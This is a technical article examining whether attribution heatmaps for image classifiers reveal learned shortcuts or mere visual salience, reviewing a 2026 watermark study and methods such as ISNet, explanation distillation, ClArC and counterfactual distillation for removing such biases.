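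Better maps alone may not solve the problem. In another experiment that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a linear model of house prices and its weights. The weights of a linear model describe it completely and accurately, but participants still struggled to spot the model's mistakes.

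## Whether maps show what a model learned or what stands out in the image

In the 2022 tests, maps for dog classifiers that had never learned to use the hospital tag marked it almost as strongly as maps for classifiers that relied on it. One possible reason is that the tag stood out in the image. In February 2026, Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe published an experiment that distinguishes this explanation from the alternatives. They conclude that relevance maps mostly reflect salience, meaning how strongly a structure stands out because of its brightness, contrast or edges, and only slightly reflect what a network has learned about that structure.

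### One watermark and three training sets

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have one, and in the third version no picture does. An ideal classifier for the confounded version would multiply the odds of "dog" by four when it detected a watermark and divide them by four when it didn't. For the balanced version, the watermark would not change the odds.

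The watermark is a translucent logo with lettering that covers about 12% of the picture. It changes a pixel of brightness x, where 0 is black and 1 is white, to 1 − w(1 − x), with w between 0.2 and 0.4. When w is 0.2, a dark pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.86.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. These are the average AUCs when the watermark appeared in a random place. A watermark in a fixed place gave equivalent results.

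| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| No watermark | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The networks trained on confounded data did best on the confounded pictures and worst on the balanced ones, so they had learned a shortcut. But they still used the animals too. A classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.8 on the confounded pictures and 0.5 on the balanced ones.

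The study compares four explanations for why a map might mark the watermark. Each predicts a different pattern of relevance on watermarked test pictures:

| Explanation | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: it predicts the label | High | Low | Low |
| Suppression: the network uses it to remove noise | High | High | Low |
| Novelty: the network has never met it | Low | Low | High |
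| Salience: it stands out | High | High | High |

Suppression is plausible here because the watermark lightens the image beneath it, and a network could learn to correct for that. The researchers also allow for a fifth explanation, some other property of the pictures that they did not control.

### Relevance on the watermark

The study's main measure is the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

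RIW = average |relevance| of the watermark's pixels / average |relevance| of all pixels

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels get no more relevance than the average pixel. A value of 2 means they get twice as much, which for this watermark is about 24% of all the relevance in the map. A map with all its relevance on the watermark would have a value of 8.3.

The researchers applied five attribution methods to 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates its scores from gradients. They used LRP-αβ with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. For comparison, they also scored the pictures themselves and the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. Neither uses a network. The table gives averages over cats and dogs for a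 watermark in a fixed place. The last column gives the range over the three kinds of training.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training | Same pictures without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 1.05–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 1.04–1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 1.04–1.18 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 1.07–1.20 |
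| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 0.98–1.14 |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Picture itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

RIW is therefore around 2 when the watermark is present and around 1 when it is absent, regardless of training. Informativeness cannot explain why the values are nearly as high after balanced training as after confounded training, and suppression cannot explain why they are highest for networks that never had a watermark to correct for. Novelty may contribute to those highest values, but it cannot explain the high values in the other two columns. Only salience predicts high values in all three columns.

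The edge detector's 1.69 is almost the same as the values for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and both LRP rules after balanced training. However, two maps can put the same share of relevance on a watermark and differ everywhere else.

The researchers also looked for the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the maps of watermarked pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for every method and every kind of training, and also when they used the edge detector's output or the pictures themselves. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a watermark can be visible in such a pattern without having high values there. In the pictures themselves, for example, it would show up as an area of unusually low variation, because it compresses the brightness of the pixels under it to a fifth or two fifths of their original range.

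### How much the training mattered

Across all three kinds of training in the study, the presence of the watermark explains 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains only 2% or 3%. The researchers conclude that the methods can barely tell an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

The second figure is lower than it should be for that purpose, because it comes from watermarked and unwatermarked pictures together. Suppose a method worked perfectly, with an RIW of 2 when a network with confounded training received a watermarked picture and 1 in the other three cases. Training would then explain only a third of the variation. The presence of the watermark would explain another third, and the combination of the two would explain the rest. (Training could explain more if the maps also marked the place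 where a watermark was missing, which is informative too when the place is fixed.)

The published averages and standard errors are enough to estimate the share for watermarked pictures alone. The same calculation on all the pictures gives the published 2% and 3%, which confirms that those figures include unwatermarked pictures.

| Method | Presence of the watermark (published) | Confounded or balanced training, all pictures (published) | Confounded or balanced training, watermarked pictures (estimate) |
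|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 15% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 19% |

The maps thus contain more information about the shortcut than the study suggests, though still not much. If RIW values follow a bell curve, someone who was given one map of each kind and chose the one with the higher RIW as the product of confounded training would be right about 72% of the time with LRP-ε and 75% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures are optimistic because the researchers averaged each picture's RIW over five networks, while an auditor usually has one network and nothing to compare it with.

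The maps also depend on the model. By the same estimate, the choice among the three training sets accounts for 40% to 66% of the variation in RIW among watermarked pictures. The pictures were identical, so the differences must come from the networks. The researchers therefore go too far when they say that the maps depend on the test pictures largely independently of the model. They accept that they cannot completely dismiss informativeness and novelty.

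The watermark received the most relevance in networks trained without watermarked images. Ranking networks by RIW to find shortcuts would therefore put the networks that had not learned this shortcut at the top.

Some of that relevance may still be correct. When half the test pictures had a watermark, the AUC of these networks fell from 0.897 to 0.850, so the watermark did affect their output. A map that marks the watermark is right about that influence, but it would be a mistake to infer that the networks learned a shortcut. The networks with balanced training are a clearer case of a false alarm. Their AUC was between 0.878 and 0.888 on all three test sets, which suggests that the watermark did not push them towards either animal. But AUC does not measure how much the output changed on each picture, and these networks may have used the watermark to correct the brightness beneath it.

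### Inverted colours

A light watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To find out which attracts relevance, the researchers repeated the experiment with an inverted encoding, in which 1 is the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures contain the same information, and the new networks learned the shortcut just as well. After confounded training, their AUC was 0.922 on confounded pictures and 0.782 on balanced ones.

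The maps changed a great deal. With LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the relevance in that area after all three kinds of training. Integrated Gradients did the same after confounded and balanced training but showed no visible shift for networks trained without watermarks. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the relevance, so the two LRP rules gave opposite results for the same images.

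The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark under both encodings, but under the inverted one, the watermark's appearance made the area look less important in the LRP-ε maps. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses LRP-ε to find shortcuts.

Inverting the encoding does not change how much the watermark stands out to a person or what the edge detector finds. If visual prominence drove LRP-ε, the relevance should not have dropped. A drop would be expected from a method that multiplies by the pixel value, since the watermark's pixels are now close to zero. The researchers count high pixel values as a form of salience and conclude that raw intensity matters more than edges. For LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, "reference-value bias" would be a more precise term than "salience". Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ behaved as if they responded to edges or other visible structure.

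The original encoding allows a rough estimate of how much the pixel values contribute. Adding the watermark raises the RIW of the picture itself by 43%, from 0.98 to 1.40. Gradient × input would show the same increase in a network that was equally sensitive to every pixel. After balanced training, the increase was about 60% for both Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, so brightness alone could account for much, but not all, of that increase.

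The comparison between encodings doesn't fully isolate the effect of the encoding, because the researchers trained new networks on the inverted pictures. Rewriting the first layer of an existing network to accept inverted values would isolate it by keeping the learned function the same.

### Lighter and darker pictures

In a second experiment, the researchers manipulated a cue that covers the whole picture. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and converted each from red, green and blue values to hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted the lightness values to follow a fixed distribution with an average of 1/3 for darkened pictures, 2/3 for lightened ones and 1/2 for the rest.

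In the confounded version, half of the animals were darkened and half of the vehicles were lightened, so every dark picture showed an animal and every light one a vehicle. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darkened and another quarter lightened. In the baseline version, all pictures had the middle brightness distribution. The brightness cue was much more harmful than the watermark. Networks trained on the confounded version had an AUC of 0.968 on confounded pictures, but only 0.643 on balanced ones. The other networks stayed between 0.875 and 0.898 on every test set.

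The researchers divided the relevance assigned to the lightness values by the average relevance for all three kinds of value, so 1 means an equal share and 3 is the maximum. After confounded training, dark and light are equally good evidence, each for its own class, so a map that showed what the network had learned should give lightness more relevance in both dark and light pictures than in ordinary ones. After baseline training, there is no reason to expect this difference.

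Deconvolution's maps reflected what the networks had learned. It gave lightness more relevance in both dark and light pictures after confounded training, and showed no noticeable difference after the other two kinds of training. The other four methods gave lightness more relevance in light pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of training. Black is represented by zero in these networks, so methods that multiply by the input tend to give dark pixels low scores. Deconvolution does not multiply by the input, which may be why it did not have this problem.

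Training still had some effect on the other methods' maps. The gap between dark and light pictures was wider after confounded training, especially with LRP-αβ. The maps responded more strongly when the network relied on lightness, but in the wrong direction for dark pictures.

### Objections to the study

RIW ignores the sign of the relevance, so it may hide a difference between the networks. Suppose the watermark has ten pixels. After confounded training, each might have a relevance of +0.2 for "dog", for a total of +2. After balanced training, five might have +0.2 and five −0.2, for a total of zero. If the rest of the map is the same, RIW is the same in both cases, although the watermark favours "dog" only in the first.

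The researchers argue that practitioners would in any case regard an area with two or three times the average relevance as important. That is probably true of people who glance at a heatmap, and it is enough to show that they can be misled. But one might read the same map better by adding up the signed relevance over the watermark and comparing the total with the change in the score when the watermark is removed. The researchers have published their code, so this would be fairly easy to test.

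Another objection is that the networks relied only partly on the watermark, so its informativeness may have had little chance to affect the maps. The lightness experiment largely addresses this, because its networks depended heavily on the cue and most of the maps still followed brightness.

All the results also come from one type of network, a small one with three convolutional layers, and from attribution methods with default settings. The researchers reply that similar networks are common in research on explanations, and that Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same α and β for a convolutional network in 2019. They did not tune the methods because tuning normally requires knowing which pixels should be relevant, and users do not know that. A method tuned to highlight lesions that doctors have already outlined may also fail to reveal anything the doctors did not expect.

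This is a good reason not to tune a method on the correct answers, but it does not apply to combinations of LRP rules that users choose in advance. A special rule for the first layer could matter a great deal here, because the inverted colours suggest that the pixel values are a main cause. The researchers say that without a theory of when the methods work, better results in some settings would offer users little guidance. That is a fair warning to users, but it also limits how far the researchers' own negative result extends to other networks and rules.

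LRP's developers do not appear to have published a reply. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) still gives the usual account, in which attribution scores indicate how strongly each feature contributed to a decision. Delzer and Bender work in the machine-learning group at Technische Universität Berlin, where several of LRP's developers have also worked. They cite the copyright tag on the horse pictures as a popular example of a shortcut.

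### The horse tag reconsidered

Tests with edited pictures had confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in the horse pictures, and the 2026 experiment gives no reason to doubt this. But the experiment weakens the conclusion that LRP highlighted the tag because the classifier relied on it. The tag was conspicuous, so LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it.

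The original study gives some evidence that the maps do not only show what stands out in the image. When Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped the deep network, which did not rely on the tag, relevance fell on the horse and rider. If salience were the whole explanation, the tag should have stood out in both models' maps. But the two models were very different and needed different LRP rules, and the published maps cover only a few pictures. The garbage truck maps give similar evidence, since they marked the logo for CLIP, which relied on it, but not for the two models that did not.

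The same 2019 study contains a measurement that closely resembles RIW. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. They divided the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the wall by the average relevance of the whole screen. Over six training runs, the paddle gained relevance as the networks learned to aim the ball. Later, relevance moved to the corners, where the networks had learned to dig tunnels. The 2026 researchers point out that the important objects in Atari games contrast sharply with plain backgrounds. This could explain why the maps mark them at all, but not why the relevance moves from one object to another during training, since the game's graphics stay the same. (The scenes may differ, however, because a better player reaches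 different positions.)

Zhou and colleagues varied reliance and visibility separately in their bird pictures, though they did not test LRP. In one experiment, they raised r, the share of original labels they kept, from half to all. As r rises, the bird becomes a better clue, while the watermark looks the same and still predicts the label perfectly. For a network that makes almost no mistakes, the Shapley value assigns the artefact at least 1.5 − r of the credit, so the minimum falls from 100% to 50%. SHAP's relevance on the watermark did fall clearly as r rose, which salience cannot explain. The plain gradient also stayed near the predicted range, but only for pictures that contained the watermark. When the artefact was blur, noise or a change of colour or brightness, no method, including SHAP, followed the prediction.

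In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made each artefact more or less visible, for example by increasing the watermark's lettering from 7 to 15 pixels. All the labels were random, so an accurate network had to use the artefact at every level of visibility. Under a strong form of the salience hypothesis, relevance on the artefact should rise with its visibility, but it did so consistently only for SHAP on the watermark. Even that rise could have occurred because larger letters fill more of the region used to measure relevance. Visibility is therefore not the main influence on every map, but the maps did not track reliance well either. As the networks became more accurate during training and had to depend more on the artefact, most methods showed only a slight or irregular increase in relevance.

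Together, these results suggest that maps can depend on what a model has learned, but that they often depend more on the image's pixel values and visible structure.

This matters for methods that sort maps into groups. SpRAy, for example, could group watermarked pictures together even for a network that ignores watermarks, if the maps highlight the watermarks anyway. The group would still help find pictures with something in common, but it would not show that the network has a separate strategy for them. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis to show how to find spurious correlations with its programs. Someone who applies the same steps to a new model needs to add an intervention before concluding that a group reflects a shortcut.

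### Planted features that are easy to see

Tests that plant artefacts and measure only detection have the same problem, since a bright tag or sharp-edged patch may receive relevance whether or not the model uses it. The 2026 researchers raise the same doubt about medical studies, because brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. They recommend benchmarks in which informative features blend in with the rest of the image.

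Faint features would make the tests fairer but would not show how a method treats conspicuous ones, such as real hospital tags. A network trained without such a tag is a poor control, because the tag's novelty can raise its relevance, as it may have done in the 2026 experiment. Balanced training avoids this problem by using images in which the tag appears equally often in every class. The tag is then as visible and familiar to the control network as to the biased one, but it does not predict the label.

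## Removing a learned bias by training on relevance

A relevance map may mark a watermark because the network relies on it or only because it stands out in the picture. Another way to tell is to train the network until its maps no longer mark the cue, then measure whether the network still uses it. If lowering the relevance also lowers the reliance, the maps had marked a cue that the network did use. These experiments cannot show how often maps mark cues that a network never relied on, because in those cases there is no reliance to reduce.

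### Penalising relevance on the background

ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network) is a training method for removing reliance on image backgrounds. It needs a mask for each training picture, showing which pixels belong to the object. During training, the software computes LRP maps of the network in its current state and measures how much relevance falls outside the object. Training then minimises

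loss = (1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · background relevance loss

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. This works because LRP's rules are differentiable, so the software can calculate how each weight affects the map. The finished network needs neither masks nor maps.

A background cue can decide the outcome by lowering the scores of the losing classes, so the original ISNet makes a map for every class score of every picture. Its training time therefore grows with the number of classes. Bassi and colleagues estimated that 120 dog breeds would take about two months. Their Faster ISNet, which took about a day, has three variants:

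- Selective ISNet explains ln(P/(1 − P)), which depends on all the class scores, for the class with the lowest score.
- Stochastic ISNet explains one randomly chosen class per picture, and half the time this is the class with the highest score.
- Dual ISNet explains all the class scores in one joint map. If a watermark has a relevance of +2 for "horse" and −2 for "dog", the two cancel, although the watermark moves the scores apart by 4. This variant therefore also penalises a second map made with a positive-only rule, in which nothing can cancel.

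Bassi and colleagues added background cues to the training images and tested each network with the same cue, without it, and with a misleading cue that pointed to the wrong class. For handwritten digits, the cue was a set of white pixels whose position depended on the digit. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 65.4% without the cue and to 12.4% with the misleading one. The original ISNet scored 98.5% on all three test sets, the same as a network trained without the cue. The faster variants scored between 96.7% and 98.3%, also without any drop.

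For the dog breeds, the cue was a number in the background that stood for the breed. These are the AUCs:

| Network | Cue as in training | No cue | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Separate network removes the background first | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
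| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (GAIN) | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

The ISNets' performance hardly depends on the cue, so they have stopped relying on it. Two of them also beat the 0.809 reached by a network trained on pictures without the cue, probably because the masks taught them where the dog was. Also penalising the relevance maps of hidden layers raised Selective ISNet's score to 0.900.

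In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise COVID-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The average F1 score was 0.546 for an ordinary network, 0.773 for the original ISNet and between 0.715 and 0.770 for the faster variants. The researchers had not added an artificial cue to these X-rays, so the improvement may have several causes. It is consistent with the LRP maps, which showed the ordinary network responding to text and marks outside the lungs. ISNet cannot remove a shortcut inside the lungs, because the mask treats everything there as part of the object.

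### When the map improves and the model does not

A penalty on the map might make a network look unbiased without removing the bias. Both of the older methods in the last two rows of the table have failed in this way.

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises the gradient at the background pixels. On the dog pictures, training reduced the penalty by making the network's gradients smaller instead of making it rely on the dogs, and its predictions still depended on the misleading cue.

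GAIN penalises Grad-CAM maps, which are computed at a late layer on the assumption that each position there carries information from the same place in the picture. A network can learn to break this assumption by moving background information to positions over the object. GAIN worked on the dogs, but on the X-rays the network trained with it learned to produce maps that hid its attention to the background, and its F1 score was only 0.466.

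LRP optimisation is not fully immune to this kind of deception, although Bassi and colleagues describe it as immune. LRP follows the signal back to the pixels, so moving information between positions would not hide it. Suppose, however, that a hidden neuron outputs c = 1 when it detects a watermark and c = 0 otherwise, and a later neuron outputs ReLU(1 − c). Without the watermark, the later neuron outputs 1, but c is 0 and so receives no relevance. With the watermark, the later neuron outputs 0 and has no relevance to pass down. The LRP map therefore never marks the watermark through this route, even though the watermark changes the later neuron's output.

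The skin-lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues showed a related failure. A penalty removed most of the relevance on a coloured patch, but the network still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Explaining every class, as ISNet does, helps with that case but not with the neuron above. A clean map after training therefore does not prove that the bias is gone. The tests with misleading cues answer this objection for the cues they cover, because they measure the network's answers without using a map.

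### Learning from another network's maps

ISNet cannot help if the cue lies on the object itself. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, propose training a student network to reproduce the LRP maps of a teacher that does not use the cue. If T and S are the relevance scores of the teacher and the student for the same picture, the loss is

d = Σ|T − S| / √(Σ|T| · Σ|S|)

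For example, if the teacher gives the object 4 and the watermark 0, and the student gives each 2, the loss is (2 + 2)/√(4 · 4) = 1. It falls to zero only when the maps match. The researchers average this loss over several map sizes, because small maps are less noisy and easier to match. They explain the teacher's preferred class half the time and a random class the other half, so that the student also learns to reject classes for the right reasons.

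This loss uses no labels and does not compare the two networks' predictions. But the researchers usually copied the teacher's last layer into the student and froze it, so the student received slightly more from the teacher than its maps.

They used three datasets in which every training picture contained a cue. In the first, each digit had its own colour, and the teacher had learned from randomly coloured digits. In the second, the dogs of each of two breeds wore a different tie, and the teacher was CLIP, which had not trained on these pictures. In the third, each kind of object had its own type of background, and the teacher received versions with random noise as the background. The accuracies were as follows:

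| Pictures | Training | Cue as in training | New cue or none | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Ordinary | 100% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| | Match the teacher's answers | 100% | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| | Match the teacher's LRP maps | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Dogs with ties | Ordinary | 92.1% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| | Match the teacher's answers | 86.1% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| | Match the teacher's LRP maps | 79.2% | 81.2% | 77.2% |
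| Objects on backgrounds | Ordinary | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| | Match the teacher's answers | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| | Match the teacher's LRP maps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Both kinds of student had the same teacher, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the maps, which was large for the digits and the objects. The teacher's maps must therefore contain information about which features it relies on that is not apparent from its answers to the same pictures. This is some of the best evidence that LRP relevance reflects more than salience, since training on maps that mostly followed brightness and edges would be very unlikely to make the student ignore a conspicuous colour.

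The results on dogs are less convincing. All the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 101 pictures, so the 2-point advantage under the misleading cue probably amounts to two pictures. In this experiment, the researchers also trained the student's last layer on the teacher's answers to make training easier. Matching simple maps of how active each region of a late layer was, with no attribution, gave 78.2% accuracy, slightly better than LRP.

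The result for coloured digits is surprising because the colour lies on the digit. A heatmap that adds up the red, green and blue scores would highlight the digit whether the network used its shape or its colour. The loss can compare the three colour channels separately, so training can use information that a person looking at the heatmap would miss.

Training on gradient × input maps did not work. Students that matched them reached only 24.7% on the objects, even with the usual backgrounds. LRP-ε makes a small change to the backward pass of gradient × input. The Faster ISNet study shows that, in ReLU networks, LRP-ε multiplies the signal at each active neuron by a/(a + ε), where a is the neuron's output. With ε = 0.01, a neuron with an output of 1 passes on 99% of the signal and one with an output of 0.01 passes on half. Bassi and colleagues credit this damping of weak neurons with making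 LRP maps less noisy and easier to train on.

ISNet also did badly on the objects, with accuracies of 26.0%, 15.2% and 13.8%, even though the researchers had tuned it on pictures without the spurious backgrounds. It lost most of its accuracy and still did worse when the background was misleading. Penalising LRP relevance can therefore fail too, and the failure is again visible in the accuracies.

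### Correcting the internal representation

A mask does not help with a cue such as overall brightness, which covers the object as well as the background. Class artifact compensation (ClArC) instead removes the cue from the network's internal representation. Fraunhofer HHI, a German institute where several of LRP's developers work, describes three steps in its overview *Class Artifact Compensation*: identify an artefact, estimate how the network represents it, and compensate for it. To identify artefacts, the institute uses SpRAy, which groups similar relevance maps.

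For the second step, a person labels pictures as containing the artefact or not, and the software looks for a direction h in a hidden layer's activations, called a concept activation vector, that corresponds to the artefact. Researchers have often trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and used its weights as h, but the classifier can also give weight to suppressors. In Example A, if X₁ and X₂ are the activations of two neurons and the class stands for the artefact, adding the artefact changes only X₁, but the classifier's direction is (0.70, −0.71). The covariance of each activation with the label gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

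Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, tested this by adding artefacts to pictures and recording how the activations changed. In the network VGG-16, the covariance direction was over 90% aligned with the average change, compared with less than 60% for directions from linear classifiers. Heatmaps of the different directions often looked equally good, so a convincing heatmap did not guarantee a correct direction.

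There are several ways to carry out the third step. Augmentative ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all pictures and retrains the later layers, so that the artefact no longer distinguishes the classes. Projective ClArC needs no retraining. It sets the activation along h to the average for clean pictures whenever the network runs. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, retrains the later layers with an extra penalty

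(∇ₐf · h)²

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations a. The penalty is zero when a small change along h has no effect on the output. The earlier layers stay frozen, since otherwise the artefact's direction could move away from h.

Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. They brightened X-rays of hands, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin pictures, and added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs, each time in a single class. The fourth cue was already in the data, as people wearing collars in CelebA are less often blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean pictures and then on pictures with the cue:

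| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| RRR | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 93.7% / 91.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
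| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

RR-ClArC performed best or tied for best on pictures with the cue, but much of the shortcut remained when the cue was the hidden message. The method can also damage useful features that the network represents in a direction similar to the cue's. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, it lowered accuracy on clean CelebA pictures from 96.6% to 92.0%.

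Users can restrict the penalty to one class. This matters for the timestamp, which is irrelevant to the fish "tench" but resembles the digits on a digital clock. Projective and Augmentative ClArC suppressed the timestamp for every class and made the network worse at recognising objects like digital clocks, while RR-ClArC could exclude those classes from the penalty.

These results are also evidence about LRP, because RR-ClArC does not train on LRP maps. The researchers made the maps after training, and in the examples they show, the corrected networks put less relevance on the artefacts. Training did not directly reward clean maps, so it is less likely that the maps look clean while the networks still rely on the artefacts. The accuracies also confirm that this reliance fell.

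### Finding and removing artefacts in medical images

Reveal2Revise detects and corrects biases in a four-step cycle: reveal a bias, model it, revise the network and evaluate it again. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied an extended version to images of skin lesions and the digestive tract, chest X-rays, and electrocardiograms.

Researchers looked for biases by grouping ordinary LRP maps and, separately, the relevance scores of a hidden layer. Grouping the ordinary maps revealed a planted black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, because it was always in the same place. Maps that marked rulers did not form a group because the rulers' positions varied, but grouping by hidden-layer scores put these cases together. Methods that look for unusual behaviour can miss a very common shortcut. When half the heart recordings of one class contained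 planted noise, those recordings formed a coherent group but did not appear as outliers.

Once researchers have a direction h for an artefact, LRP can locate the artefact in an image. The network's activations a give a score for how strongly the artefact is present, s = Σ aᵢhᵢ. Each hidden neuron's starting relevance is its own term in this sum, Rᵢ = aᵢhᵢ. With activations of 3, 1 and 2 and a direction of (1, 0, −0.5), the neurons start with 3, 0 and −1, and the score is 2. LRP then passes this relevance down to the pixels as usual, which produces a relevance map. A threshold turns the map into a mask that methods such as RRR can use.

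This map shows where the network detects the artefact, but not whether its prediction depends on the artefact. The map can also differ from what a person would outline. For the black circle, the overlap between the automatic and correct masks was consistently low because the networks responded mainly to the circle's border. Middle layers were best for locating timestamps, and earlier layers were best for locating the circle.

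Experts can also sort the pictures by the score s, inspect those near the top, add any missing labels and recalculate the direction. Pahde and colleagues found unlabeled rulers and pacemakers in some of the highest-scoring pictures.

For the last two steps, they corrected ResNet50 networks and added each planted artefact to test pictures of all classes. Every method improved accuracy on these pictures and reduced the artefact's relevance. Reactive ClArC, a version of Projective ClArC that changes only pictures meeting a condition such as containing the artefact, gave the following results:

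| Artefact | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy with artefact | Relevance on artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle on skin pictures | 87% | 60% | 42% |
| Timestamp on digestive-tract pictures | 97% | 92% | 19% |
| Brightness of chest X-rays | 81% | 76% | not measured |

The circle kept more relevance than the timestamp and still did more harm, as expected if relevance reflects how much the model relies on an artefact. But the two artefacts cover different areas, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The first row also shows that a correction can be far from complete.

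### Scarce data and counterfactual pictures

In most of these experiments, the researchers had plenty of pictures or knew the cue. Delzer and Bender tested correction under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. The correlation was also in the validation set, the pictures used to choose a method's settings. They compared RR-ClArC, Projective ClArC and a counterfactual method with two methods that use no explanations, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly, such as horses without a watermark. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a set with equally many pictures from each group, so if the smallest of four groups has five pictures, the set has 20.

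Delzer and Bender found that the explanation-based methods generally did better, and that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) improved generalisation most consistently. It works in five steps:

1. Change each picture as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the network changes its answer.
2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the new answer is right.
3. If it is wrong, add the changed picture to the training data with its original label.
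4. Discard the pictures for which the new answer is right.
5. Retrain the network and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a network has learned to associate smiling with a bold watermark. The software may change the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" just by making the watermark bolder. The teacher rejects the new answer, and the network then trains on the picture of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, a combination that may have been rare or missing in its data. CFKD therefore works even if the cue and the label always occur together, whereas the other four methods need examples in which they don't.

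Counterfactual images can also expose shortcuts that are hard to recognise in a heatmap. A heatmap shows where the relevance falls, so it can't separate a background's texture from its colour when both occupy the same pixels. The changes in a counterfactual show whether the network responded to an object's colour, texture or size. A counterfactual can also add a feature that was absent from the original image, which a heatmap of that image can't mark. However, the generator can miss the relevant change or produce an adversarial example, whose tiny changes alter the network's answer without revealing anything a person can recognise.

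Bender was also the lead developer of CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The ranking also provides little support for relevance maps, because CFKD does not use them. In this study, LRP mainly supplied group labels, through SpRAy, to the methods that need them, and SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

Delzer and Bender found that the small groups also made tuning unreliable. If the validation set contains only a few pictures that break the spurious pattern, which settings appear to work best depends on chance. CFKD offers a different measure, the share of changed pictures for which the teacher accepts the new answer, but someone has to judge those pictures. An unbiased model can replace the expert in large experiments, though a hospital that already had such a model might have little need to correct another.
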